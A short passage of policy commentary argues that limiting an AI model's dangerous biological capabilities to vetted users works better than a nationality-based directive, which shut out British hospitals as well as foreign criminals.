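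A split in access can help or hurt, depending on how governments choose whom to exclude. Limiting a model's most dangerous biological abilities to vetted users, whatever their nationality, would reduce a weakest-link risk in both blocs. The June directive excluded people by nationality, so it shut out both British hospitals and foreign criminals.
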